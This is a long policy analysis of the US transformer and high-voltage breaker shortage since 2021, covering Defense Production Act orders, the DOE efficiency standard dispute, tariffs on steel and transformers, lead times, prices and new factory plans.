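The two reports state the main result differently. The first forecasts that total capacity will *increase by* 160 to 260% from its 2021 level by 2050, which would make it 2.6 to 3.6 times as large. The second, from November, puts capacity in 2050 at 160 to 260% *of* the 2021 level, or 1.6 to 2.6 times as large. The November wording is probably correct, since the report uses it twice. Wood Mackenzie's statement that NREL expects installations to triple seems to follow the earlier wording.

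Capacity grows by about 1.6 to 3.4% a year on the November reading. Manufacturers could probably keep up with that growth if they could predict it, but NREL found that they know little about what drives utilities' orders. Utilities will routinely replace 60 to 80% of today's transformers by 2050, and the forecast depends heavily on whether they install bigger ones, which they haven't yet decided. Demand forecasts differ even among neighboring utilities. Three in Massachusetts forecast increases in peak demand by 2050 of up to 193%, 230% and more than 400%.

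### The 2022 Defense Production Act determination

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president support industries that national defense depends on. In the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2022), dated June 6, President Biden found that transformers and other grid components were essential to defense and that American industry could not supply them in time without federal action. The Department of Energy could then expand production through purchases, purchase commitments and other measures. Biden signed similar orders that day for solar equipment, heat pumps, insulation and a group of hydrogen technologies, according to the Department of Energy's *President Biden Invokes Defense Production Act to Accelerate Domestic Manufacturing* (2022).

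The order gave the department authority but no money. Utility groups sent the department joint comments on how to use the act in November 2022, but Chopra and Boucher found that no later bill had set aside funding for transformers. The order therefore probably did little to shorten waits, which more than doubled between 2021 and 2024.

President Donald Trump issued new Defense Production Act determinations in April 2026 that again covered grid equipment, according to ENR's *Trump taps Defense Production Act to address grid equipment energy project bottlenecks*. WPXI's *Butler steel mill gets millions of dollars to boost production of material* (2026) reports that the federal government also contributed $75 million to an expansion at the Pennsylvania mill of Cleveland-Cliffs, the only American producer of the grain-oriented steel used in transformer cores. The project should raise output by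 25%, but the company doesn't expect to finish it until 2028.

### The fight over the efficiency standard

The alternating magnetic field in a transformer heats its core, wasting energy even when no customer is using power. Federal law requires the Department of Energy to review its efficiency standard for distribution transformers at least every six years and to choose the strictest one that is technically feasible and economically justified. On December 28, 2022, during the shortage, the department proposed a standard that would have changed the material used in most cores.

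The alternative to grain-oriented steel is amorphous metal, an alloy cooled too quickly to form crystals. Its magnetization reverses more easily, so an amorphous core wastes far less energy. But the metal comes in very thin, brittle ribbon and carries a weaker magnetic field, so the core has to be larger. The proposal would have shifted almost 90% of distribution transformers to amorphous cores according to Power Magazine, and nearly 95% according to Wood Mackenzie.

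Manufacturers, utilities and homebuilders objected to the proposal. According to the homebuilders' association, NAHB (2024), grain-oriented steel had more than 95% of the market, and factories had tooled their lines for it. Wood Mackenzie adds that companies can't convert these lines to amorphous cores, so they would have had to build new lines and redesign thousands of models. In February 2023, a coalition of trade groups warned that the proposal would probably worsen the shortage (Riley, 2023, *Coalition opposes DOE's proposed conservation standards for distribution transformers*). NRECA wanted the department to keep the existing standard, encourage amorphous cores with incentives and focus on raising production. According to the Office of Senator Hyde-Smith, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro also lobbied the administration, arguing that the proposal would cost jobs at the Cleveland-Cliffs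 mill.

The main argument for a stricter standard is that the department assumes transformers last 32 years on average, so an inefficient one bought during a shortage wastes energy for decades. A larger amorphous steel industry would also have given manufacturers an alternative to relying on a single domestic steel mill. The objectors had the better argument about timing, because factories would have had to rebuild their production lines while already behind on orders, but they had a weaker response to the argument about long-run savings.

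The final rule, which the department announced in April 2024, was a compromise. About 75% of the market can keep using grain-oriented steel. Manufacturers have until April 23, 2029 to comply, which Utility Dive reported was two years longer than under the proposal. The rule lowers the limit on energy losses in oil-filled transformers by 5% or 20%, depending on size. With a 20% cut, a transformer that loses 1% of the power passing through it would lose 0.8%. The 2.5 MVA oil-filled units common at data centers need only the 5% cut.

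The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2024) estimates that oil-filled transformers bought over 30 years under the rule will use 13% less energy than they otherwise would. Buyers would save a net $0.56 billion to $3.41 billion, depending on the discount rate applied to future savings. Manufacturers of these transformers would spend about $187 million on new designs and equipment. NRECA welcomed the final standard in *DOE Finalizes ‘Much Improved’ Standard for Distribution Transformers*. The manufacturers' association, NEMA (2024), still called the original proposal "burdensome and unnecessary".

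The dispute can't have caused the shortage, which began earlier, and the standard doesn't cover large power transformers. But the dispute may have prolonged the shortage of smaller ones, because companies had little reason to build a grain-oriented steel line that might soon be obsolete. Wood Mackenzie says the longer deadline, along with strong demand, gave manufacturers the confidence to expand.

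In June 2026 the Department of Energy reopened debate over the 2024 standard by asking whether it was harming national security, domestic production or the supply of materials. This time utilities defended the standard and broadly opposed any change in their July comments, according to *DOE mulls changes to Biden-era transformer rule, raising utility concerns* (Walton, 2026). Andrew deLaski of the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for efficiency standards, also objected.

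## Tariffs and import dependence in transformers and electrical steel, 2018 to 2026

The United States imports about four-fifths of its large power transformers, and most of its transformer factories depend on foreign steel or cores. Since 2018 President Trump has used tariffs and security orders to try to move some of this production to the United States. After 2021, any such measure also raised the cost of equipment that was already scarce.

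### Where American transformers come from

*The Effect of Imports of Transformers and Transformer Components* (2020), a Commerce Department investigation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, has the most detailed count. In 2019, American factories made 137 transformers rated above 100 MVA, and buyers imported 617. Four were exported, so imports made up 82% of the 750 that stayed in the country. Their share by value was lower, at 73%, because the average American unit cost about $1.7 million and the average import about $1 million.

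Imports mattered much less for smaller transformers in 2019, but that has probably changed. The Commerce Department put the import share that year at about 20% for the category closest to distribution transformers, which covered only oil-filled units of up to 10 MVA. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), citing Wood Mackenzie, gives an import share of about 50% for distribution transformers. Some of the difference may come from definitions, but demand has also outgrown American factories.

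| Year | Type of transformer | Import share of US market |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Large power | 81% by value |
| 2019 | Large power, over 100 MVA | 82% by number, 73% by value |
| 2019 | 10 to 100 MVA | 28% |
| 2019 | Oil-filled, up to 10 MVA | 18 to 21% |
| About 2025 | Large power | About 80% |
| About 2025 | Distribution | About 50% |

The United States imported 617 large power transformers in 2019, of which Mexico supplied 202, more than any other country. Austria's were worth the most, at $188 million of the roughly $620 million total. South Korea's sales to the United States fell from 128 units in 2016 to 67 in 2019. China sold the United States 47 units in 2015 and 31 in the first half of 2020.

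Mexico supplied 34% of American transformer imports by value in the year to July 2026, according to the Climate Leadership Council. About 95% of Mexico's transformer exports go to the United States, so Mexican factories have few other customers if tariffs rise.

### How mills make grain-oriented steel

A mill starts with very pure steel containing about 3% silicon, which makes it harder for stray currents to flow. It rolls the steel to a thickness of 0.18 to 0.35 millimeters and removes nearly all the carbon in a furnace. It then heats the coils in hydrogen for several days, at up to about 1,200°C. Fine particles in the steel keep most crystals from growing, while a few that point along the strip keep growing and absorb their neighbors. If the chemistry or temperature is slightly wrong, the wrong crystals grow and the coil loses much of its value.

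For the best grades, the mill also scribes thin lines on the surface to reduce energy losses. Lines made by laser stop working if a factory reheats the steel, which it has to do when it bends a long strip into a wound core. Many makers of distribution transformers therefore want steel with pressed or etched lines, which survive reheating. In 2020 no American mill made this steel, and Nippon Steel of Japan was the main source.

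Two American companies made grain-oriented steel until 2016, when Allegheny Technologies stopped and cut 350 jobs. That left AK Steel as the only American producer, and Cleveland-Cliffs bought it in March 2020. The same month, Cleveland-Cliffs' chief executive, Lourenco Goncalves, warned members of Congress that the company would have to close its electrical steel plants in Butler, Pennsylvania, and Zanesville, Ohio, unless the government limited imports of transformer cores.

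AK Steel blamed foreign rivals for its losses. The Commerce Department had found that several of them were dumping, or selling in the United States below fair value. But in 2014 the International Trade Commission, which decides whether imports have harmed an American industry, found no serious harm, so the United States imposed no duties. The European Union has found that AK Steel itself dumped steel. Customers blamed AK Steel's old equipment. The Core Coalition, an industry group, told the Commerce Department that the company charged more than its foreign competitors even after they had paid a 25% tariff.

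Both accounts are plausible, and each problem made the other worse. AK Steel said it couldn't justify investing at the prices it was getting, and without investment it couldn't make the grades that customers increasingly wanted. Its widest high-grade strip measured 920 millimeters, while the cores of larger transformers need more than 932. Factories can join two pieces, but this costs more and wastes energy. A tariff couldn't make buyers switch to American steel when no American mill made the grades or widths they needed.

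### The tariff that moved core-making abroad

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds threaten national security. In 2018 Trump used it to put a 25% tariff on steel from most countries. South Korea and Brazil accepted quotas instead. The tariff covered grain-oriented steel but not finished cores or the cut sheets, called laminations, that go into them.

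This gave core makers a good reason to leave the United States. Steel accounts for about 60% of the cost of laminations and cores. If an American factory makes a core for $100, including $60 of imported steel, the tariff raises its cost to $115. A factory in Mexico can buy the same steel without paying the American tariff, and in 2018 it could ship the core to the United States duty-free. The head of Orchid Monroe, a Wisconsin core maker, said imported cores often cost less than the company paid for American steel alone.

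Imports of grain-oriented steel fell by 56% between 2018 and 2019. Imports of cores rose from $22 million in 2015 to $167 million in 2019, with 52% coming from Canada and 45% from Mexico. Neither country makes grain-oriented steel, so their core makers bought it mostly from Japan, with some from China and Russia.

The customs figure may be too low. Transformer makers told the Bureau of Industry and Security that they bought $410 million of wound cores in 2019, about 75% of them imported. That would be roughly $308 million of imports, nearly twice the official total for all types of core.

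The steel tariff was one of several causes. Core-making began to expand in Canada and Mexico in the mid-2010s, when companies feared antidumping duties on foreign steel. Stricter efficiency standards in 2016 also led transformer makers to redesign their cores and look for new suppliers. The tariff then further weakened American core makers. By 2020, three of ten small American companies that had made laminations or cores for sale had shut down their domestic operations.

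In October 2020 the Commerce Department found that imports of laminations, cores and large power transformers threatened national security. It was wary of extending the tariff to cores, because higher costs would probably push transformer factories abroad as well. It recommended agreements under which Canada and Mexico would buy more American steel. It also recommended combining a loan to modernize production with a national stockpile.

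Trump took no action within the legal deadline, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Releases Electrical Transformers Section 232 National Security Report* (2021). The Commerce Department didn't publish its Section 232 report on transformers until July 2021, when lead times were already starting to grow.

### Antidumping duties on Korean transformers

Antidumping duties apply to imports sold for less than fair value, which is often measured by the price in the exporter's home market. If a manufacturer charges $5 million for a transformer in South Korea and $4 million for the same one in the United States, the duty is 25% of the U.S. price, or $1 million, which equals the difference. The United States has collected such duties on large power transformers from South Korea since 2012.

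The duties brought some production to the United States. Hyundai moved work to its factory in Alabama, whose output was exempt, and this largely explains the fall in Korean imports after 2016. In 2020 another Korean company, Hyosung, bought a transformer factory in Memphis that Mitsubishi was leaving, and planned to invest $103 million and hire 131 people.

Total American capacity hardly grew, though. Mitsubishi's exit eliminated about 200 jobs in Memphis, and ABB closed a factory in St. Louis in late 2018, moving some of the work to Quebec. ABB had announced the closure in 2017, before the steel tariff, so the tariff didn't cause it. American factories used 39.9% of their large-transformer capacity in 2010 and still less than 40% in 2020, after eight years of duties on their Korean competitors. Buyers had other foreign suppliers, and total imports stayed between 500 and 700 units a year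 from 2015 to 2019.

### Higher tariffs since 2025

In March 2025 Trump ended the exemptions and quotas that some countries had negotiated on steel, and in June he doubled the tariff to 50%. The administration also extended the tariff that year to many more products that contain steel. This could in principle fix the problem with cores, because a foreign factory can no longer avoid the tariff by turning steel into another product. On July 30 Trump added a 50% tariff on copper products, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Makes Major Changes to Section 232 Tariffs* (2026).

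Trump also taxed imports from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that this law doesn't authorize tariffs. The metal tariffs stayed in effect because he had imposed them under Section 232.

On April 2, 2026, Trump replaced the single 50% tariff rate with several tiers. White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs* describes a temporary lower rate for listed industrial machinery and electrical grid equipment.

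| Product | Tariff from April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Articles made almost entirely of steel, aluminum or copper | 50% |
| Products made substantially of those metals | 25% |
| Listed grid equipment, through 2027 | 15% |
| Listed grid equipment made with American metal, through 2027 | 10% |
| Listed grid equipment, from January 1, 2028 | 25%, or 10% with American metal |

The tariffs now apply to a product's full customs value, according to EY's *US presidential proclamation modifies Section 232 tariffs on steel, aluminum, copper* (2026). Before April, importers of a product that merely contained steel usually paid only on the value of the metal. For example, the tariff on an $8 million transformer containing $2 million of taxed metal would have been 50% of the $2 million, or $1 million. It is now 15% of the full $8 million, or $1.2 million. At these rates, the change raises the tariff whenever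 the taxed metal is worth less than 30% of the product's price.

Some products are exempt from the tariffs if the covered metals make up less than 15% of their weight, according to the National Law Review, but a transformer is mostly steel and copper and is unlikely to qualify.

These tiers are the best guide to the rates in December 2026, though the rules have kept changing. The White House proclamation *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* later amended them again. In July the Commerce Department was planning a process for applying the copper tariffs to more products (Hawkins 2026, *Commerce Department weighing more copper tariffs*). In October it defined how to measure the American content of metal products from Canada and Mexico, which can qualify for a tariff discount (Law360, *US Sets Rules For Mexico, Canada Metal Tariff Discount*). To know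 what a transformer will cost, a buyer has to check its exact tariff code, its country of origin and the source of its metal.

### Chinese capacity and the security orders

In 2020 China had at least 30 makers of large power transformers, and each of the top three could produce twice as much as the whole American industry. China's exports of oil-filled transformers above 10 MVA averaged $894 million a year from 2014 to 2019, compared with $636 million for South Korea and $372 million for Germany.

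American officials worry that China could use Chinese-made equipment to sabotage the grid, or cut off supplies in a crisis. In May 2020 President Trump signed an order allowing the Department of Energy to block grid equipment from foreign adversaries. The department issued only one ban, to protect important defense sites. President Biden suspended the order soon after taking office, and the department revoked the ban in April 2021.

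Trump returned to the idea on August 26, 2026, in the order *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026). The order cites the growth of data centers and AI as a reason that an attack on the grid would now do more damage. It covers substation transformers, high-voltage breakers, turbines, backup generators and some uninterruptible power supplies. It excludes equipment for local distribution, so it probably doesn't cover the small transformers beside a computer hall, though it may well cover a campus's 345 kV transformers.

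Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, called President Trump's order a ban on foreign equipment tied to any of 24 countries, of which China matters most to the power industry. The order had no immediate effect in practice. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment*, the Department of Energy must first write rules, due by December 24, 2026, and then decide which transactions to prohibit. The order relies on IEEPA, which lets a president block foreign transactions in an emergency.

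The uncertainty may already be affecting purchases, because the eventual bans can apply to any deal begun after August 26. A developer who ordered a Chinese transformer in September could find out in 2027 that installing it is illegal. A Mexican or Korean transformer might also be at risk if a Chinese company supplied a critical component. But the order defines "foreign-produced" as not manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States, so final assembly in an American factory might be enough to avoid a ban. The department can also publish a list of approved suppliers, which would remove much of the doubt.

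Lawyers expect the order to make power projects slower and more expensive, according to Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos*. Trabish (2026) reported in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* that industry groups supported protecting the grid but wanted limits based on what equipment can do rather than where it comes from. That is reasonable for transformers, because the core and coils can't receive instructions over the internet. The attached sensors and controls sometimes can, but a buyer could get those from another supplier. Buying them separately wouldn't help if China stopped selling spare parts.

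China can also restrict supply through export controls. In 2025 it limited exports of rare-earth magnets, and shipments to the United States fell sharply. In October it announced controls on some foreign-made goods containing Chinese-processed rare earths, though it later paused them. The Climate Leadership Council worries that similar rules could one day cover the materials that other countries use to make transformers. China is the world's largest producer of grain-oriented steel, but it has used most of it at home, so American buyers are more vulnerable to losing Japanese or Korean supplies than Chinese ones.

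### What a 25% duty costs

If the 1,000 MW campus imported its five substation transformers at $8 million each, they would cost $40 million before duty. A 25% duty would add $10 million, and the temporary 15% rate for listed grid equipment would instead add $6 million.

The higher figure is more realistic for new orders. With a wait of about two and a half years, a transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive around the middle of 2029, when the 15% rate will have expired unless the government extends it. The buyer will probably bear the cost. When the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2020, Norton Rose Fulbright's *Possible transformer tariffs under review* noted that sellers had refused to absorb new import duties in many recent contracts.

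A utility with $40 million to spend on such transformers could buy five without the duty but only four with it. If it buys five with the duty, it will normally ask its regulator to let it recover the extra $10 million from customers. Across 500,000 customers, that is $20 each before interest.

A $10 million duty would matter little to an AI developer. Epoch AI estimates that each building costs $3.9 billion, so a campus with eight buildings costs about $31 billion, and the duty would add about 0.03%. If capital costs 8% a year, leaving one finished building idle costs about $6 million a week, so the developer would rather pay the whole duty than wait two more weeks. The duty is therefore unlikely to stop many data centers, but it makes it a little harder for utilities to compete with them for the same transformers.

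### Do tariffs bring new factories?

Tariff supporters can cite Hyundai's plant in Alabama and Hyosung's in Memphis, where duties gave foreign companies a reason to produce in the United States. They can also argue that without the 2018 tariff, Cleveland-Cliffs might have closed its electrical steel plants, leaving every American transformer factory dependent on imported steel when the shortage began. Because a factory lasts for decades, a few years of higher prices might be worth paying for a more secure supply.

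The steel tariff raises costs for the American transformer factories it is supposed to help. Grain-oriented steel made up about 25% of the cost of producing a transformer in the Commerce Department's survey, so if a 50% tariff passes fully into the price of steel, a factory's costs rise by about 12.5%. Importers pay a 15% tariff on foreign transformers on the grid-equipment list, which leaves the American factory an advantage of only about 2.5 percentage points. The copper tariff could eliminate that advantage. Buying American steel may not avoid the increase, because the only American producer of grain-oriented steel can raise its prices when imports become more expensive.

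In 2020, American factories for large transformers had plenty of unused capacity, and a duty on imports might have filled it fairly quickly. During a shortage, factories already have more orders than they can handle, so a duty raises prices for several years before it can increase domestic production.

Many things besides tariffs on transformers and electrical steel can decide an investment, as a cancelled factory in Weirton, West Virginia, shows. Cleveland-Cliffs used to make tinplate, the thin coated steel in food cans, at a mill there. It idled the mill in April 2024, affecting about 900 workers, after the International Trade Commission rejected duties on imported tinplate. In July 2024 the company announced that it would make distribution transformers on part of the site, but it later cancelled the plan.

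Cleveland-Cliffs' planned transformer plant would have cost $150 million, including a $50 million forgivable loan from the state, according to WV MetroNews' *Cleveland-Cliffs sent official letter declining state financial incentives* (2025). It was to open in the first half of 2026, employ 600 people and make three-phase distribution transformers, the kind that data centers need. The plant would also have given Cleveland-Cliffs a guaranteed customer for its electrical steel. Few companies were better placed to benefit from tariffs on foreign steel and transformers.

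Cleveland-Cliffs dropped the plan in May 2025. Goncalves said the company's partner was having second thoughts about the project's scope and location but still intended to add capacity (T&D World, *Cleveland-Cliffs Pulls Plug on Plan to Build West Virginia Transformer Plant*, 2025). Cleveland-Cliffs had just lost $483 million in a quarter and was idling all or part of five other sites (Transformer Technology, *Cleveland-Cliffs Scraps Weirton Transformer Plant Plans*, 2025). The company cited tariffs as well as its finances (Transformers Magazine, *Cleveland-Cliffs pauses Weirton transformer factory plan*).

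The losses and the partner's doubts are enough to explain the decision, so Weirton is weak evidence that tariffs drive factories away. It more strongly suggests that protection and a state loan can't save a project whose owner is short of money. Other manufacturers have gone ahead with new American factories since 2024, but record orders and much higher prices would have encouraged them to expand even without tariffs.

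Delaying the planned rise to 25% until 2028 makes some sense, because it spares buyers part of the cost while transformers are scarce, and a factory approved in 2026 might open at about the time the protection increases. But an investor has to believe the rate will last, and Washington has changed the metal tariffs several times since the start of 2025. The Commerce Department's 2020 proposal to lend money for modern steelmaking equipment would have addressed the missing grades of steel more directly, without raising the price of every imported transformer in the meantime.

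## Transformer and high-voltage breaker supply since 2024

By 2024, AI developers were waiting for transformers alongside utilities and solar companies, and waits stayed long over the next two years. Manufacturers announced several new factories, but most would not start production until 2026 or later. High-voltage circuit breakers also ran short, and companies have invested much less in expanding breaker production.

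### Lead times and prices

American buyers waited an average of 138 weeks for a power transformer in the first quarter of 2025, up from about 120 in 2024. The average fell to 128 weeks in the second quarter, according to *Making the connection* (2025), a slide deck Wood Mackenzie produced with the trade group American Clean Power. The wait for step-up transformers fell from 148 weeks to 143, but the wait for three-phase padmount transformers, the kind that stand beside computer halls, rose from 30 weeks to 46 in a single quarter. That was still well below the 2023 peak, when EE Power put the wait for distribution transformers at more than 100 weeks.

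Wood Mackenzie sorts transformers by type, not voltage, so its averages combine units of very different sizes. Virtue Market Research, which sells market reports, gives rough lead times by size for 2024 and 2025 in *Transmission & Substation Equipment Lead Times*. Transformers of 10 to 100 MVA took 18 to 30 months, up from 8 to 12 before 2020. Larger ones took 30 to 50 months or more, up from 12 to 18. If these figures are right, the 128-week average is close to the minimum wait for the 300 MVA units at the 1,000 MW campus.

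In late 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) estimated transformer lead times at 18 months or longer, while Tuddenham reported "more than two years." The estimates cover different mixes of transformer sizes, so they can't show whether the average lead time has changed since mid-2025.

Transformer prices rose fastest before the AI boom, at least in the United States. Wood Mackenzie found that power transformers cost 77% more in 2025 than in 2019, and step-up transformers 45% more. Power transformer prices rose only 15% between January 2023 and March 2025, so they must already have been about 54% above the 2019 level by January 2023 (1.77 ÷ 1.15 = 1.54), two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. EE Power, citing Wood Mackenzie, expected transformer prices to rise another 20 to 30% in the coming years.

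### What the main studies measured

The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a panel of company executives and state and local officials, advises the president. Its June 2024 draft, *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers*, relies on published reports and about six weeks of meetings. Executives from four transformer companies briefed the panel: Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, ERMCO and Xignux, the parent of Prolec. Those from Hitachi Energy and Xignux described waits of two to four years, and one American factory reported a five-year wait.

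NIAC took its 120-week average from Wood Mackenzie, so it doesn't independently confirm Wood Mackenzie's figure. NEMA (2024), the manufacturers' association, gave the same number that September when it welcomed NIAC's recommendations.

For *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) surveyed the industry in 2024 about equipment for lines above 66 kV. The survey found that the average wait for large power transformers was 1.8 times as long in 2023 and 2024 as in 2021 and 2022. The report's charts don't give the number of respondents. Most of the 21 experts named in its acknowledgments work for European grid companies, equipment makers or trade groups, so the study is a better guide to the world market than to the United States.

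| Study | Evidence | Lead time | Price increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIAC, June 2024 | Company briefings and published reports, US | Two to four years, five at one factory | 80% since the start of the pandemic |
| IEA, February 2025 | Industry survey, worldwide | Up to four years for large units | About 75% since 2019, after inflation |
| Wood Mackenzie, September 2025 | Its own lead-time and price data, US | 128 weeks for power transformers, 143 for step-up units | 77% and 45% since 2019 |

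The IEA and Wood Mackenzie price increases differ more than they appear to. The IEA's 75% is adjusted for inflation, and without that adjustment it would be about 115% at American inflation rates. The IEA also dates the sharpest rise to after 2022, later than Wood Mackenzie's data suggest. Prices for large custom units probably rose later, and by more, than prices for the average American transformer.

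American buyers may also wait longer because American utilities usually sign a separate contract for each project, while European grid operators increasingly sign agreements that cover several years of purchases. Hitachi Energy, for example, has an eight-year agreement with Sweden's grid operator, with deliveries from 2027 to 2032. Manufacturers told NIAC that European utilities had already reserved much of their capacity with commitments of five to ten years.

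### How large is the American deficit?

In 2025, Wood Mackenzie estimated in *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits* that the United States was 30% short of power transformers and 10% short of distribution transformers. Another of its articles puts the distribution transformer shortage at 6%, and the September slides put the power transformer shortage at 39%.

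The slides' 39% is the shortfall as a share of supply, so it doesn't mean that the shortage got worse. If buyers want 139 transformers and manufacturers can supply 100, the shortfall is 39% of supply but 28% of demand, which is close to the earlier estimate. The slides also put the deficit in step-up transformers at 100% of supply, while EE Power gives 47%, presumably as a share of demand.

All these numbers come from Wood Mackenzie's own estimates of annual supply and demand, and they are a poor guide to the supply of the largest transformers. The 2025 shortfall in the slides is 7,373 power transformers. If that is 39% of supply, American buyers wanted about 26,300. The Commerce Department counted only about 750 transformers above 100 MVA in the American market in 2019. Even if that number had doubled by 2025, they would make up only about 6% of the demand Wood Mackenzie estimated, so the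 shortage of 300 MVA units could be much smaller or larger than 30%.

The deficit is also hard to reconcile with the lead times. If orders exceeded output by 39%, the backlog would grow by about 20 weeks of production each year. But the average wait was only eight weeks longer in the second quarter of 2025 than in 2024, and it was falling. Much of the demand probably never became firm orders; Wood Mackenzie says long lead times were causing delays and cancellations. The 30% deficit is therefore better evidence of how many transformers buyers wanted than of how fast the backlog was growing.

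### High-voltage breakers

A large substation needs more breakers than transformers. In a common layout called breaker-and-a-half, three breakers serve every two circuits, so crews can repair a breaker without cutting off a circuit. The 1,000 MW campus has five transformers. With two incoming lines, it would have seven circuits and need about 11 breakers at 345 kV.

American demand for high-voltage breakers rose 68% between 2019 and 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie. In 2025 it exceeded supply by 20%, about half the deficit for power transformers. Prices for circuit breakers of all kinds rose 47% between January 2021 and March 2025, including 8% in the final year. The high-voltage figures may not describe 345 kV breakers well, because the source slides apply "high-voltage" to switchgear of only 16 to 75 kV.

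Estimates of the wait for high-voltage breakers differ widely. Electrical Trader's *Regional Supply Chain Delays for Transformers* gives 151 weeks, up from about 75 before 2021. Virtue Market Research gives 12 to 18 months, up from 6 to 9. In both estimates, the wait doubled. Electrical Trader resells equipment and benefits if buyers worry about factory waits, but several of its other figures match Wood Mackenzie's, so the 151 weeks may also come from there. For a developer, a firm quote would be more reliable than either estimate.

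Breaker makers are also changing the gas in their products. When a breaker's contacts separate, current keeps flowing through an arc of very hot gas. Most high-voltage breakers blow sulfur hexafluoride (SF6) across the arc. SF6 cools the arc and captures free electrons, so the arc goes out when the alternating current passes through zero. But over a century, leaked SF6 traps more than 20,000 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The European Union and California have begun to phase it out of new equipment.

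At lower transmission voltages, manufacturers can separate the breaker's contacts in a vacuum and use dry air as insulation outside it. At 345 kV a single vacuum gap is rarely enough, so they mostly use other gas mixtures. Each new design has to pass tests in a high-power laboratory, and a company that sells both kinds has to run two product lines.

There is little evidence that this has slowed production, though it could. Virtue Market Research lists SF6 alternatives as a constraint only on gas-insulated switchgear, a compact type for which it reports waits of 18 to 24 months. It attributes the constraints on ordinary high-voltage breakers to shortages of semiconductors and other electronic parts.

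Companies have announced little investment in new breaker factories. Wood Mackenzie counted more than $2.6 billion of announced investment in wire, switchgear and breakers. Wire accounted for almost $1.7 billion, which leaves about $0.9 billion for switchgear and breakers of every voltage. Hitachi Energy is building one of the few new breaker plants, in Pennsylvania. If transformer supply improves first, breakers could become the item that delays new substations.

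### New transformer factories

Manufacturers announced about $1.8 billion of transformer factories for the North American market between 2023 and September 2025. Rystad Energy expected nearly 200 GVA (200,000 MVA) of new annual capacity to open in 2026, with the United States adding the most. The factories will make many sizes for many kinds of buyer, and they won't reach full output in their first year. At full output, if they made only 300 MVA units, they could produce about 667 a year, enough for 133 campuses with five transformers each.

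| Manufacturer | Investment | What it adds | Planned start | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai Electric | About $270 million | 30% more capacity, in the US and South Korea | Early 2026 | Korean exports at risk from tariffs, September 2025 |
| Siemens Energy | $150 million | Its first US power transformer factory, in North Carolina | Early 2027 | Under construction, August 2025 |
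| Eaton | $340 million | Three-phase transformers, in South Carolina | By 2027 | Planned, August 2025 |
| Toshiba | $60 million | 50% more capacity, in India | By 2027 | Expanding, early 2025 |
| Hitachi Energy | $528 million | 10 to 160 MVA transformers, in Mississippi | 2029 | Construction due to begin in late 2026 |

The table combines figures from the IEA, EE Power, Wood Mackenzie and Kowalski.

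Even a fairly small factory can take years to start production. Siemens Energy announced its factory in 2024, and that spring an executive told NIAC that tax incentives for American-made products had influenced the decision. In August 2025 the company was still building the factory and expected to start production in early 2027, about three years after the announcement. The first customer will wait longer, because a large transformer takes months to build and test. A developer who ordered from another factory on the day of the announcement, with a 120-week wait, would have received a transformer in 2026.

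Hitachi Energy's new Mississippi plant will be more than twice as large as the company's existing one six miles away. But it won't make transformers above 160 MVA or 230 kV, so it can't supply the 300 MVA, 345 kV transformers in the example campus. A developer connecting at 230 kV could use seven of the plant's largest units and a spare. The plant might also help buyers of bigger transformers by taking orders for smaller ones away from factories that make both.

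Some of the first output from new factories will go to customers who ordered years ago. Hitachi Energy's backlog more than tripled in four years to over $30 billion, according to the IEA, though this includes other equipment. HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung, the two big Korean makers, had a combined backlog of more than $10 billion in late 2024.

### What limits a finished factory

A factory can ship only as many transformers as its scarcest input allows. Suppose a new factory has space to assemble 60 a year and can test 50, but the company can buy core steel for only 40 and has trained enough winders for only 20. It will ship 20. Hiring more winders will raise output to 40, where the steel supply becomes the limit.

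A shortage of workers is often the first limit on expanding production. American manufacturers told NIAC that it was one of their largest obstacles, partly because some factories are in rural areas with few people to hire. A company that opens a new plant can move experienced winders there to train new workers, but its older plant then makes fewer transformers.

The IEA estimates that materials can make up more than half of a large transformer's cost. Wood Mackenzie reported that electrical steel prices had risen by 20% or more within a couple of months in 2025. Manufacturers also complained about copper wire for the windings. Copper is widely available, but few suppliers can draw and insulate it to the exact specifications a large transformer needs.

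Bushings and tap changers can also hold up a transformer that is otherwise complete. A bushing is an insulated conductor that carries current through the wall of the transformer's steel tank. At 345 kV it is several meters long, and its maker builds the insulation from many layers of paper and foil, then dries it and fills it with oil or resin. A tap changer is a switch that adds or removes turns of a coil to keep the output voltage steady, usually while the transformer is at full load. Only a few companies make tap changers for the largest units, and a transformer factory can't easily switch to another model after it has designed the coils.

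Standard designs might be the cheapest way to increase output from existing factories. By one estimate, American buyers can choose among more than 80,000 different distribution transformers. One large manufacturer told NIAC that standard designs could raise output at its current plants by a "significant factor". But a utility that adopts a standard design may have to change its substations and its stock of spare parts, while other buyers get most of the benefit through shorter queues.

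Manufacturers' fear of another slump is harder to fix. Companies that expanded during the housing boom of 2004 to 2007 suffered when orders fell after the 2008 financial crisis. NIAC proposed that the government act as buyer of last resort, buying transformers whenever factories were running below a set share of capacity, storing them, and selling them during the next shortage. This would protect manufacturers from the worst of a glut without subsidizing them during a boom. Choosing which transformers to store would be difficult, since a custom unit may fit only one substation.

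NIAC also set a goal for American factories to make half the country's large power transformers by 2029, up from about 20%. That share had barely changed by 2025, and the Mississippi plant won't open until 2029.

### Will supply catch up before 2030?

Wood Mackenzie's forecast comes close to saying yes for large transformers. EE Power reports that it expects the power transformer deficit to shrink from 30% in 2025 to 5% in 2030. The September slides give the forecast in units:

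| Type | Shortfall in 2025 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 7,373 | 1,106 short |
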